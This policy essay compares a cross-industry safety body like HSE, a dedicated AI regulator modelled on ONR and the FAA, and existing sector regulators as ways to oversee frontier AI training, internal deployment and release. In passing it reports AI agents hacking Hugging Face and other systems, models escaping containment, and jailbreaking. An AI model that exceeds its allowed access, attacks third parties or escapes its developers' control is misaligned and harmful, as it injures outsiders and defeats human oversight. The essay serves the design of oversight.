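# Single-regulator and sector-regulator designs for overseeing high-hazard AI activities

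## Three ways to organise safety oversight of AI

Safety regulation consists of the laws and public enforcement bodies that states use to protect workers and bystanders from dangerous work. Most of it was developed for mines, factories, railways, aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Several governments are now considering something similar for advanced AI, above all for the most capable general-purpose models. A handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, train these models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

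Britain and the United States already have government bodies that test such models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but testing is much less than regulating. In September 2026, ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reported a parliamentary committee's finding that developers deal with AISI voluntarily, and that British regulators have no power to test a model before release or to hold it back. A state that wants binding powers over AI can give them to a safety body that already polices many kinds of dangerous work, to a new regulator for the AI industry alone, or to the existing regulators of medicine, finance, transport and other sectors. Which of these makes sense depends a lot on where the harm starts.

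### Where harm can start

Product law mostly assumes that danger begins when a customer gets hold of the product. With AI it can begin earlier, and elsewhere.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early paper on applying industrial safety methods to AI, classes designing, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as "development", and releasing a system to users or applying it to real tasks as "deployment". But in the later phases of training, a modern model already writes and runs code, uses software tools and tries things out. If containment fails at that point, the damage occurs outside the company before there is any product to regulate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next. The first is research, in which models train inside sealed-off computing environments ("sandboxes"), followed by internal deployment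 and then external deployment. OpenAI acknowledges that during research it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment, meaning its disposition to do what its developers intend. It names its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board as the reviewers.

Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model it has built, before releasing it publicly or without ever releasing it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use the most advanced systems this way first, because researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour and a model that does some of their work gives the company a lead over its rivals.

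Internal deployment is a distinct hazard because companies set up models so differently for their own staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that companies often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, including dangerous ones that the customer version would refuse. Staff can rewrite the system's standing instructions. The system may be able to change the company's code, call on other AI systems and launch training runs, and so help build its successor. An employee with the right permissions could use it to cause harm deliberately, or cause harm by accident with a badly written prompt. Few people outside the company would know, because the customers, journalists and independent researchers who find faults in public products never see the internal version. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors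 from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit detailed trial protocols before testing begins.

Outsiders cannot tell how common the worst combinations are. Stix and colleagues concede a "significant information gap", and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) identifies that gap as the main problem and proposes specific disclosures for the public and for regulators.

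After public release, harm can come from how people use a model. Someone may ask a chatbot for help with a weapon, or a hospital may build a model into a service that then misreads scans. Far more people are exposed than when the model is used only inside the company, but problems are also more likely to be caught, because the product comes in versions, the developer can filter and log requests, and users complain.

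Cyber capability, the ability to find and exploit software weaknesses or conduct attacks with little human help, is a property of a system and can appear at any of these stages. The victim is typically a third party who runs a network and may have no dealings with the developer. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) links several American bills to one such case in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

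### The three designs

A cross-industry safety body regulates many kinds of dangerous work under a single law. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is the standard example. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act, HSE oversees construction sites, farms, chemical plants, offshore oil platforms and laboratories that handle hazardous pathogens. Under this design, the regulator would treat a frontier AI developer as another operator of hazardous work, like a refinery or a laboratory.

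A sector regulator covers all the hazardous activities of a single industry. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does this for British nuclear sites, and an AI equivalent would oversee a model from training through internal use to release. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Those on domestic safety cite agencies such as the NRC and the US Federal Aviation Administration as possible blueprints, and several call for a single external oversight body. Works that start from the nuclear case were always likely to favour this design, so the review is better evidence of the design's appeal than of its merits.

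Point-of-use regulators are existing bodies that each oversee the use of AI in their own field. Britain roughly follows this design today. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* put the number of UK regulators with some remit over AI at 13 or more, none of them dedicated to it. HSE is again the industrial example. It is working with standards bodies on benchmarks for AI that interacts with machinery, and if a factory robot injures a worker, HSE has an interest in the matter whether or not AI was controlling the robot. The same organisation can therefore appear in two designs, overseeing the factory's use of an AI system in this one and the developer's training and running of that system in the other.

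Politicians use "single regulator" differently from specialists in safety regulation. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for "a single AI regulator". Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, had told a House of Lords debate in June that existing regulators should adopt a set of principles, and that he did "not support having a single AI regulator" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the language of safety regulation, Sobel wants and Harper opposes a sector regulator, meaning one that oversees AI alone. In occupational safety, a single regulator means something like HSE, which covers many industries. Sobel and Harper disagree about whether to have a sector regulator or point-of-use regulators, and neither mentions a cross-industry body in these remarks.

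The word "sector" can also mislead. A sector regulator for AI treats AI itself as the sector. AI policy papers tend to use "sector-specific" for the regulators of medicine or finance, which are point-of-use regulators. *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a 2023 draft from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, uses the term this way.

### The legal tools

Whoever the regulator is, the kit of legal tools is fairly small, and HSE uses nearly all of it.

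A general duty obliges an operator to control the risk it creates but lets it choose how. The Health and Safety at Work Act, in HSE's summary, sets out what operators must achieve "but not how they should achieve it". It requires them to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A prescriptive rule names the precaution. For example, a general duty could require an operator to keep the risk of a model escaping its test environment as low as is reasonably practicable, while a prescriptive rule could ban live internet connections on training clusters. A prescriptive rule is easier for an inspector to check but likely to go out of date sooner. HSE prefers goals wherever possible, and the law adds specific requirements for some of the more dangerous work.

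Under permissioning, unlike the other two approaches, an operator may not begin or continue work until the regulator has agreed. According to HSE's *Permissioning and licensing*, that agreement can be a consent, a licence, a letter of conclusion, or acceptance of a safety case or safety report. HSE reserves permissioning for work of significant hazard, risk or public concern, for instance where one event or a linked series of events could kill several people. A licence permits something otherwise unlawful, such as manufacturing explosives or stripping asbestos.

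Such a decision often rests on a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In Britain, the operators or owners of offshore oil and gas installations write them. Context matters a great deal for AI, because a sound safety case for a public chatbot would not show that the same model is safe when it has permission to change its developer's code.

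Frontier developers have begun to take up the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), however, warns that a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has identified, and that relying on one may create a false sense of safety because current methods capture AI hazards poorly. Regulators therefore have good reason not to rely on safety cases alone.

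Inspections let the regulator check whether a plant matches its paperwork. A stop order, which HSE calls a prohibition notice, requires an operator to cease a dangerous activity, and ignoring one is a crime. Operators also send the regulator incident reports, which in British industry cover near misses as well as deaths and injuries. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of frontier models to report serious incidents, but the evidence in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* suggests that this early system is unreliable. OpenAI did not report an incident of May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal a month later. LawAI suspects that doubt about the scope of the duty is part of the reason.

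### Which body, and which tool

The choice of regulator is separate from the choice of regulatory tool, though people often argue about them as one question. The Energy Act 2013 moved responsibility for ordinary, non-nuclear safety on nuclear sites from HSE to ONR. ONR follows HSE's approach to permissioning for high-risk work of this kind, so the tool stayed the same when the regulator changed. Several bodies can also enforce one set of rules together. HSE, ONR and the environmental agencies of England, Scotland and Wales form a joint authority for the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations, which apply to sites such as chemical plants.

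Proposals can also differ in the powers they give the same body. Two American proposals from 2026 would both have the Department of Commerce act against dangerous AI. Under the Frontier Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. The other is a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. As the law firm Baker Botts describes it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. It could do so only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's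 control.

How well a regulator can oversee AI depends on its powers as well as on whether it covers one sector or all of them. A sector regulator that could only receive reports would have less control over a frontier developer than a cross-industry body that could stop a training run. The choice of body still matters, because a regulator can do little with a power if its staff do not understand the activity or the law it enforces does not cover it.

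### Five points in dispute

**Legal reach** is whether a regulator's law covers the activity. Kwon and Casper attribute the gap in oversight of internal use to product regulation, which imposes duties when something enters the market. HSE's law applies to work activities instead, so in principle it could cover a training run, though it may not do so in practice.

**Expertise** is an argument both for and against a new standalone agency. SCSP's draft says such an agency would gather AI knowledge and institutional memory in one place, but warns that it might struggle to attract and retain qualified staff and could draw decisions away from agencies with deep knowledge of their own fields. Existing regulators also face constraints. Computer Weekly reported that regulators giving evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 named lack of resources as the greatest hurdle.

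**Conflicts of purpose** arise when a regulator has duties besides safety. Lord Harper would have regulators balance AI principles against their existing duties on growth and innovation, and anyone who wants a safety regulator to consider only safety will object to that. Staffing can also create a conflict. SCSP's draft notes that fellows on rotation from industry would bring up-to-date skills at lower cost, but also divided loyalties.

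**Gaps and overlaps** are the usual criticism of point-of-use regulators. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that some AI harms fall to many regulators with no single body to co-ordinate them, which leaves some people with no redress. One regulator could close such gaps, but it would also remove the chance that a second regulator notices what the first one missed. The COMAH arrangement is an attempt to keep that chance without having several inspectors request the same documents.

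**Security** matters because a regulator able to judge a frontier model must see information that criminals and foreign states would also want, such as how the model's safeguards fail and which attacks it can carry out. Hatz lists sensitive information among the features that make AI hard to oversee. Some works in her review propose letting private auditors check a company's governance and security under public supervision, while public bodies keep the safety-critical model tests. Giving such material to 13 regulators creates 13 places to steal it from, but keeping it all at one regulator means a single break-in could expose everything.

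## The case for one cross-industry safety body with a general duty

The fullest argument for a cross-industry safety body comes from a British committee and concerns factories, farms and mines. Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, appointed the committee in May 1970 to review the law on safety at work. Its chairman was Lord Robens, a former Labour minister who ran the National Coal Board. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) explains that his appointment is still controversial because of his conduct after one of the Board's coal tips buried part of the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966.

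The committee's report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), is usually called the Robens Report. That July, the employment secretary told the Commons that its main proposals were a single framework of legislation and a national safety authority (Hansard, 1972). Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974, and HSE still enforces it.

### Too many rules and too many inspectorates

Accidents at work then killed about 1,000 people a year in Britain and injured about half a million. The yearly death rate in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s. But the committee found no clear trend in deaths at work within the 1960s, and it suspected that the traditional approach could bring little further improvement.

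Passing a law after each disaster had produced nine groups of statutes, with nearly 500 sets of more detailed rules beneath them. In England, five government departments and seven inspectorates shared enforcement with local councils. One chemical works could fall under four Acts and receive several sets of inspectors. But about five million people, in places such as schools, hospitals and airports, worked under no safety statute.

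The rules also went out of date. In 1972 Britain still had regulations for making felt hats (1902) and cutting files by hand (1903), and those for chemical works dated from 1922, long before the modern petrochemical industry. A new regulation under the main factory and office Acts took an average of five years to get from first draft to law, and one took fifteen. ChatGPT is less than five years old, so anyone who wants detailed rules for training AI models has to explain how to write them faster.

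More rules would not have prevented most of the accidents either. Factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months in 1966 and recorded 270 reportable accidents, but they could attribute only 50 to clear breaches of regulations. Most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

The committee's best example of divided responsibility is Dudgeons Wharf, a site with empty tanks that had once held myrcene oil. Fire officers who went to advise on demolishing the tanks decided that the site might legally be a factory, which would make it a matter for the Factory Inspectorate. The factory inspector could not tell whether factory law or construction regulations applied, and asked his superior. Two weeks later, with the question still open, there was an explosion. The government's explosives inspectors were not involved because the petroleum law on which they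 advised did not cover myrcene.

The Robens committee complained that officials had to work out whose the site was before they could ask who knew most about the danger, though it was careful not to blame the explosion on this legal confusion. The same confusion could easily arise if an AI agent escaped from a software company and disrupted a hospital.

Government departments had the problem too. Many people agreed that substances such as ammonium nitrate and liquefied petroleum gas needed tighter control, but an interdepartmental working party had been studying the matter since 1968 and, as far as the committee knew in 1972, had reached no firm conclusions.

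### One authority, and a duty on whoever creates the risk

The committee proposed merging most of the inspectorates into one national authority. The main practical reason was to pool expertise. Dust, explosive materials and toxic substances are dangerous in much the same way on a farm, in a factory or down a mine, so it made little sense for each small inspectorate to keep its own chemical, electrical and mechanical engineers. A single body could send its specialists wherever the risk was greatest.

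Mining and farming interests replied that their industries were unique. The committee agreed, but said the same was true of many industries. It pointed out that the Factories Act already covered chemicals, construction, shipbuilding and docks, each with its own special rules. It thought a single authority could cover mines and farms in the same way, and it wanted that authority to include the nuclear inspectors too.

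A defender of this model would answer the objection that AI is too strange for a general safety body by saying that its strangeness is a reason to have AI specialists and AI rules, and that HSE could have both. This answer is good but incomplete. Specialists inside a large organisation still have to compete with everyone else for money and attention, and the nuclear inspectors eventually left HSE to form ONR.

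The authority was to have its own budget, freedom from ministers in its daily work, and a chairman whom the public would recognise as the voice of safety at work. The committee found that under the old system, responsibility drifted up to senior officials and ministers with other concerns. The committee also wanted people with experience of management and trade unions to sit on the authority's governing board and have a real share in its decisions. An AI version of that board would presumably include people from frontier developers. Many would now call this regulatory capture, where an industry controls its own regulator, and a modern government could drop this part of the plan most easily.

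The other half of the proposal was a general duty. The committee thought that hundreds of detailed rules had led employers to see safety as something inspectors imposed on them. It placed the main responsibility on "those who create the risks and those who work with them". A general duty would apply even where no rule covered a particular danger, and it would let inspectors look at the whole workplace instead of working through a checklist.

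Regulations would still exist, but wherever possible they would state an aim and leave the methods to guidance that officials could revise quickly. The Asbestos Regulations of 1969 already worked this way. They required employers to keep workers from breathing dangerous amounts of dust, and the Factory Inspectorate published the levels it considered dangerous in a separate technical note. For AI, the law could require a developer to keep a model contained during training, while a code of practice set out the current tests for containment.

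The Trades Union Congress was not convinced, and told the committee that standards would suffer if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties. The committee's own report contained good evidence for the unions' side. Accidents at power presses fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971, after specific regulations came in. Neil Kinnock, then a Labour backbencher, summed up the Robens philosophy as "If we have less law, we shall have more safety", though Ashton records that he later helped the bill through.

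The committee replied that it wanted lighter rules for ordinary work so that inspectors could spend more time on serious hazards. A frontier AI training run belongs among the serious hazards, which Robens never proposed to leave to a general duty alone.

### What the 1974 Act requires

One purpose of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, listed in section 1, is to protect people who are not at work from risks that other people's work creates. These include risks from the way an organisation runs its business and from the equipment it uses.

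Section 2 of the Act requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees, so far as is reasonably practicable. This includes providing safe equipment, safe systems of work, training and supervision. Employers with five or more employees must also write down their safety policy and show it to their staff. Section 2 would do little about frontier AI, since the people most at risk from an escaped or misused model do not work for its developer.

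Section 3 protects those outsiders. An employer must run its "undertaking" so that, again so far as is reasonably practicable, people it does not employ "are not thereby exposed to risks to their health or safety". The duty covers people who have never bought or used the employer's products. On a plain reading, a company whose model could break out of a test environment and shut down a hospital's computers is exposing outsiders to a risk, even if it never releases the model. The courts have considered at length how broadly section 3 applies.

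Under a little-noticed power in the same section, regulations can require employers to tell outsiders about any aspect of the business that might affect their health or safety. A government could perhaps use this power to make developers disclose how they use their most capable models internally.

The words "health or safety" also limit the duty. Section 3 would be relevant if a cyber-capable system disabled an ambulance service, but the Act probably wouldn't apply if the system emptied bank accounts or stole a company's designs, even if the harm were enormous.

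Section 6 requires anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that people can use it safely there, to arrange the necessary testing, and to pass on safety information. Parliament had machinery in mind. A warehouse robot containing an AI model is plainly an article, but a model that an accountant uses through a web browser may well not be.

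The committee wanted a quicker means of enforcement than prosecution, which it considered a poor way to fix a known danger early. Under section 21 of the Act, inspectors can issue an improvement notice, which orders an employer to put right a breach of the law by a deadline. Under section 22, they can issue a prohibition notice, which stops an activity that in the inspector's opinion involves a risk of serious personal injury.

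A British inspector can issue a prohibition notice before any accident, and without showing that the employer has broken the law. The notice can take effect at once. If the employer appeals to a tribunal, the activity stays stopped unless the tribunal decides otherwise. Under Anthropic's draft American bill, by contrast, the government would first have to persuade a federal judge. A British inspector could in principle halt a training run the same day, but one with no training in machine learning would be very reluctant to do so.

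If a case reaches court, the prosecution must show that the employer failed to ensure people's safety, and section 40 then requires the employer to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Placing this burden on the defendant is unusual in criminal law, but it suits cases where the defendant holds nearly all the information, as a frontier developer would.

### How much safety is enough

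According to Ashton, the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" were a concession made to get the general duties into law. Their meaning comes from an older case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed on him where it had no supports. The Coal Board argued that it could not afford to prop up every roadway. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because the question was whether to prop up the roadways that needed it.

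Lord Justice Asquith described the test as a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, on the other. The employer is excused only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a precaution can be compulsory even when the sacrifice exceeds the benefit.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) also gives figures for how much risk HSE considers tolerable. The upper limit is a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Below about 1 in a million, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, Asquith's balancing test determines how much more an employer must do. HSE also suggests treating the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

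Suppose an AI developer is considering a precaution that would cut the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The calculation also needs a value for preventing one death, for which £2 million is an illustrative round figure.

- Deaths avoided per year: 1,000 × (1/10,000 − 1/100,000) = 0.09
- Value of avoiding them: 0.09 × £2 million = £180,000 a year
- Spending required if "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit: £1.8 million a year

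The courts have not fixed a ratio, and ten is on the strict side. Even so, £1.8 million a year is a small sum for a frontier developer. If the precaution cost £5 million, or delayed a major release by a few weeks, the company could argue that the law did not require it. The test is rather lenient towards rare catastrophes, despite its reputation for strictness, because multiplying a large number of deaths by a small probability gives a very small expected harm to weigh against the cost of the precaution.

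HSE's tolerability limits could lead to the opposite conclusion. HSE gives a figure for events with 50 or more deaths but no separate one for 1,000. Scaling that figure in proportion to the death toll gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths. By that limit, the original risk was ten times too high, and the developer would have to reduce it whatever the cost. An AI regulator would have to decide which of the two methods governs.

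### When nobody knows the probability

All of this assumes that someone can estimate the chance of disaster. Engineers at a chemical plant can start from records of how often valves and pumps fail. Nobody has comparable records for a model that escapes its developer's control, and experts could defend estimates that differ by a factor of thousands. A precaution that cuts the risk tenfold would then prevent thousands of times more expected harm under one estimate than under another.

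| Yearly chance before the precaution | Yearly chance after it | Deaths avoided per year | Spending required, with a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | £180 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.09 | £1.8 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.0009 | £18,000 |

A sum that can come out anywhere between £18,000 and £180 million does not settle anything.

Supporters of a general duty can reasonably reply that section 40 puts the burden of proof on the company, so uncertainty about the risk no longer helps the defence as it would under an ordinary burden. A developer that cannot say how dangerous its training run is will struggle to prove that another precaution would have been grossly disproportionate.

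The answer has two weaknesses. HSE seldom settles these questions by calculation, and usually compares what the employer did with recognised good practice. In frontier AI, good practice is whatever a few rival companies do, so if they all use weak containment, a developer with weak containment can say that it met the industry standard.

The other weakness is that the burden of proof matters at trial, which may come after the disaster. The prospect of prosecution might make a developer more careful beforehand, but the Robens committee itself doubted that fines at the time would have much effect on large firms.

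### Permission on top of the duty

The committee knew that some dangers had to be dealt with before an inspector found them. Chemical plants and fuel depots were growing, and with few exceptions a factory could introduce a new process or substance without telling the Factory Inspectorate. The inspectorates often learned of a dangerous development only after the company had already invested in it. In September 1970 a fire at a gas depot in a built-up part of London sent burning containers flying into nearby houses.

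Local councils could refuse planning permission for some developments, but not all of them had the technical knowledge to spot the dangerous ones. The tribunal that investigated the Aberfan disaster also said that a council may be at a disadvantage against a large company that has more technical experts and provides much of the area's work. A government dealing with a frontier AI developer today may be at a similar disadvantage.

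The committee therefore proposed direct controls on major hazards, including licences, and a special unit within the new authority to enforce them. It suggested building the unit around the explosives inspectors and the Factory Inspectorate's chemical specialists.

HSE now does much of this through permissioning regimes. An offshore oil or gas installation cannot operate until HSE has accepted its safety case, which must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show how the operator controls them. The operator of a large chemical site must submit a safety report and, if the site is new, wait for the regulators' conclusions before starting up. HSE and the other agencies that share this task must prohibit operation if the precautions against a major accident are seriously deficient. In both industries the general duty still applies after the regulator has agreed, so an accepted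 safety case does not excuse an operator that stops taking care.

Permissioning also helps when the probability of harm is unknown, because the regulator can ask for evidence about particular defences instead of an estimate of that probability. A developer might have to show that its agents cannot reach the internet during training even when they try, and that staff can shut them down within minutes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* is right that this evidence would miss dangers nobody had thought of, but the developer would at least have to deal with the known ones before going ahead.

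Britain could probably introduce this without a new Act. The 1974 Act allows ministers to make regulations that ban an activity unless the operator has a licence or consent. Ashton points out that regulations under the Act need not include the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". A regulation could therefore ban live internet connections on certain training clusters outright, and no developer could defend itself with a calculation like the one above.

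### What HSE does about AI now

HSE's present work on AI is much more modest. In its current statement, which includes plans for 2026/27, HSE describes its role as overseeing AI that affects health and safety in the workplaces it regulates, and AI in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery and products. More broadly, it also includes any case where AI affects its role in protecting people and places.

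HSE considers that the 1974 Act already applies to AI at work, because the Act sets aims without prescribing methods. Where a use of AI affects health and safety, employers must assess the risks, including cyber security threats, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE plans to publish guidance on how the law applies and to consult on changes to the rules for reporting accidents.

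Much of the rest is research and trials. HSE, with support from AISI, has studied how AI interacts with safety systems at major hazard sites. It has worked with ONR and the Environment Agency on trials of AI in nuclear installations. It also plans to evaluate pesticide sprayers that use AI to find their targets, and to investigate how people's judgement in hazardous industries changes when they rely on AI for some of their thinking.

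This work is meant to make AI risk familiar enough to be "managed in the same way as any other risk". HSE had used the same words in December 2025, and the later statement adds projects but does not widen the remit.

HSE controls some risks more strictly than others. It lets a shop decide how to store its ladders, but an oil company needs HSE's acceptance before it can operate a platform. Managing frontier AI like any other risk could therefore mean treating it like the platform, which makes HSE's position less complacent than it sounds when applied to a model that can attack computer networks. However, HSE does not say it would treat frontier AI this way, and its statement does not mention frontier developers or the training of their models.

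### The model applied to a frontier developer

To put a company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind under HSE, a government would therefore have to combine elements of the Robens Report, the 1974 Act and the offshore and chemical regimes.

HSE leaves most offices to local councils, so by default the inspector responsible for a frontier developer's headquarters might be an environmental health officer who otherwise inspects hotels and warehouses. Ministers would first need to transfer responsibility for these companies to HSE and set up a specialist unit there, much like the one Robens proposed for major hazards. AISI's staff would be the obvious people to test models for the unit.

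The section 3 duty would apply to training from the start, and a developer would need HSE to accept a safety case before any run above a chosen level of capability or computing power. Inspectors could stop a run with a prohibition notice if its containment looked unsafe.

A developer using a model internally would have to revise its safety case whenever it gave the model important new powers, such as permission to change the company's own code. Factories could once adopt dangerous new processes without telling anyone, and this requirement would close the same loophole for AI. That is probably the greatest attraction of the single-regulator design.

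**Public deployment** fits less well, because much of the harm would depend on what millions of customers chose to do. Section 3 would still cover the developer's conduct, and section 6 might cover some products, but HSE would need help from the regulators of medicine, finance and other fields. With **cyber-capable systems**, HSE could act on threats to life, such as an attack on a hospital or power grid, but not on theft or espionage alone.

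The government would be using an existing regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whose legal powers courts and companies already understand. Companies would have a duty to be careful even before Parliament agreed on a definition of frontier AI. HSE is taking this approach with the new carbon capture and storage industry, applying the general duties while it keeps the detailed rules under review. It also employs microbiologists alongside its specialist inspectors for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which shows that it can recruit scientists for a narrow and hazardous field, though machine-learning engineers may be harder to recruit on a public salary.

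Robens's faith in self-regulation is the part of his approach that applies least convincingly to AI. His committee believed that managers and workers naturally shared an interest in safety. In a factory they often do, because accidents hurt the people who work there and cost the firm money. But most of the people a frontier model could hurt are outside the company, and its managers are under pressure to release the next model before a rival does.

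Self-regulation also needs feedback. The Robens committee admired one firm whose accident rate was about a fifth of its industry's, and it could make that comparison because minor accidents were common enough to count. A developer could go years without a serious escape and learn very little about whether its precautions worked. HSE would so have to rely much more on permissioning than it does for ordinary employers, and on staff who could tell whether a well-written safety case was also a good one.

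## The case for one regulator for the whole AI sector

Supporters of a single AI regulator want AI to have its own regulator from the start, unlike nuclear safety in Britain, where inspectors worked inside the Health and Safety Executive before the Office for Nuclear Regulation was created. The same few companies train the most capable models, test them, use them internally, release them and secure their weights. A regulator that had overseen a model's training would already know a good deal about it when the company wanted to let it work on the company's own code, and more by the time of public release. Several regulators would each have to learn this for themselves, probably from the same overworked staff at the company.

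### Regulating at the source

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) make this case for Britain in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a book chapter from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They argue mainly that a developer is better placed to fix a fault than the firms that build products on its model. The developer usually knows more about the model's abilities, and it can change the training data or teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, while a hospital or bank that rents the model can do neither. The three authors also worry, more speculatively, that thousands of services may come to depend on a handful of models, so that one fault would affect them all at once. Governments regulate the largest banks at source for much the same reason.

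Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, is among those who would regulate uses of AI but not the technology itself. Ritchie and colleagues reply that states routinely regulate both in other fields. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and doctors have to prescribe it properly. Aircraft makers, airlines and pilots each have their own duties. The regulator that Ritchie and colleagues propose would therefore work alongside the existing ones.

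Ritchie put the argument more bluntly in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an August 2026 post addressed to a Labour government under Andy Burnham. His example is jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The state can ask the developers once to make their models harder to jailbreak, or it can ask thousands of businesses that use the models, none of which has the expertise or access to do much about it. He thinks only the developer can prevent some harms, such as a model starting sexual conversations with children, helping someone hack a bank or escaping human control.

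This argument is convincing for faults that appear wherever the model is used, but less so for faults that depend on the setting, because a developer may not know which patients a hospital sees or what its radiologists do with a doubtful scan.

Ritchie's best example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic judged too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose which businesses would get early access to prepare their defences. AISI examined the model, but the British government had no formal say in who received it. Ritchie would have given that decision to a regulator answerable to Parliament. He admits that Britain has little power over American companies, so his regulator would mostly set terms for the British market.

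### How ONR controls a nuclear site

A company may not install or operate a nuclear reactor in Britain without a site licence. Each licence covers one company at one site, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to it. The conditions cover work from construction and commissioning to decommissioning, as well as staff training, emergency plans, record keeping and incident reporting.

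Most of the conditions contain no engineering standard. They require the company to make and implement "adequate arrangements" for tasks such as controlling modifications to the plant, and ONR judges whether the arrangements are adequate. This resembles the general duty in the 1974 Act, but ONR can judge the arrangements before the work starts.

Several conditions also let ONR set hold points, which are stages the company cannot pass without ONR's consent. The company building Hinkley Point C in Somerset received its site licence in 2012 but needed a separate consent in 2018 before it could pour the concrete base for the first reactor. Operators also have to shut reactors down periodically for inspection and need ONR's consent to restart them. ONR can also order a shutdown.

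One condition requires the company to keep enough competent people to run the site safely, and to assess the effect on safety before reorganising them. An AI regulator that imposed the same condition could make a developer justify breaking up its safety team.

### How the FAA approves an aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives separate approvals to the people who design, build and fly aircraft. A manufacturer first needs a type certificate for the design. It agrees with the FAA on how to show that the design meets each requirement, then does the analysis, ground tests and flight tests. If the design has a feature that the existing standards don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

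A production certificate then confirms that the factory can build aircraft that match the approved design. Each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, and an airline needs permission to operate, which depends partly on its maintenance and its pilots' training. If a fault turns up later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires every owner of that type to fix the fault or stop flying the aircraft.

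A prototype aircraft has to fly before anyone can certify its type. It does so under an experimental certificate, with only essential crew aboard and away from crowded areas. A frontier training run is more like this test flight than like the finished aircraft to which public comparisons usually liken AI models.

### The same steps for an AI model

| Stage | Nuclear equivalent | Aviation equivalent | Task for an AI regulator |
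|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Construction and commissioning, with hold points | Test flights under an experimental certificate | Accept the case for containment before the run, then review test results at set points during it |
| Internal deployment | Operation on the licensed site | Limited flying before certification | Consent to named uses, with limits on the model's permissions |
| Public release | None, because a reactor stays where it is | Type certificate, then approval of the airline | Approve the model and its safeguards, and leave each use to the regulator of that field |
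| Later changes | Control of modifications, and consent to restart | Approval of major design changes, and airworthiness directives | Re-examine important changes, and order repairs or withdrawal |

The nuclear system fits the first two stages better because the danger then comes from something that is supposed to stay contained, while the aviation system fits release, when thousands of other organisations start using the product. A sector regulator for AI would need to borrow from both, though for some problems neither would help much.

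Developers can spread a training run over several data centres, including rented ones and ones abroad, and staff can copy the finished model because it is a set of files. An AI licence would therefore have to attach to the company rather than to a site. This would work for a company whose staff and computers are in Britain, but British inspectors could not walk into a data centre in Texas as the Office for Nuclear Regulation's inspectors can at Hinkley Point. Britain could bar the model from its market, but that would not address an accident during training.

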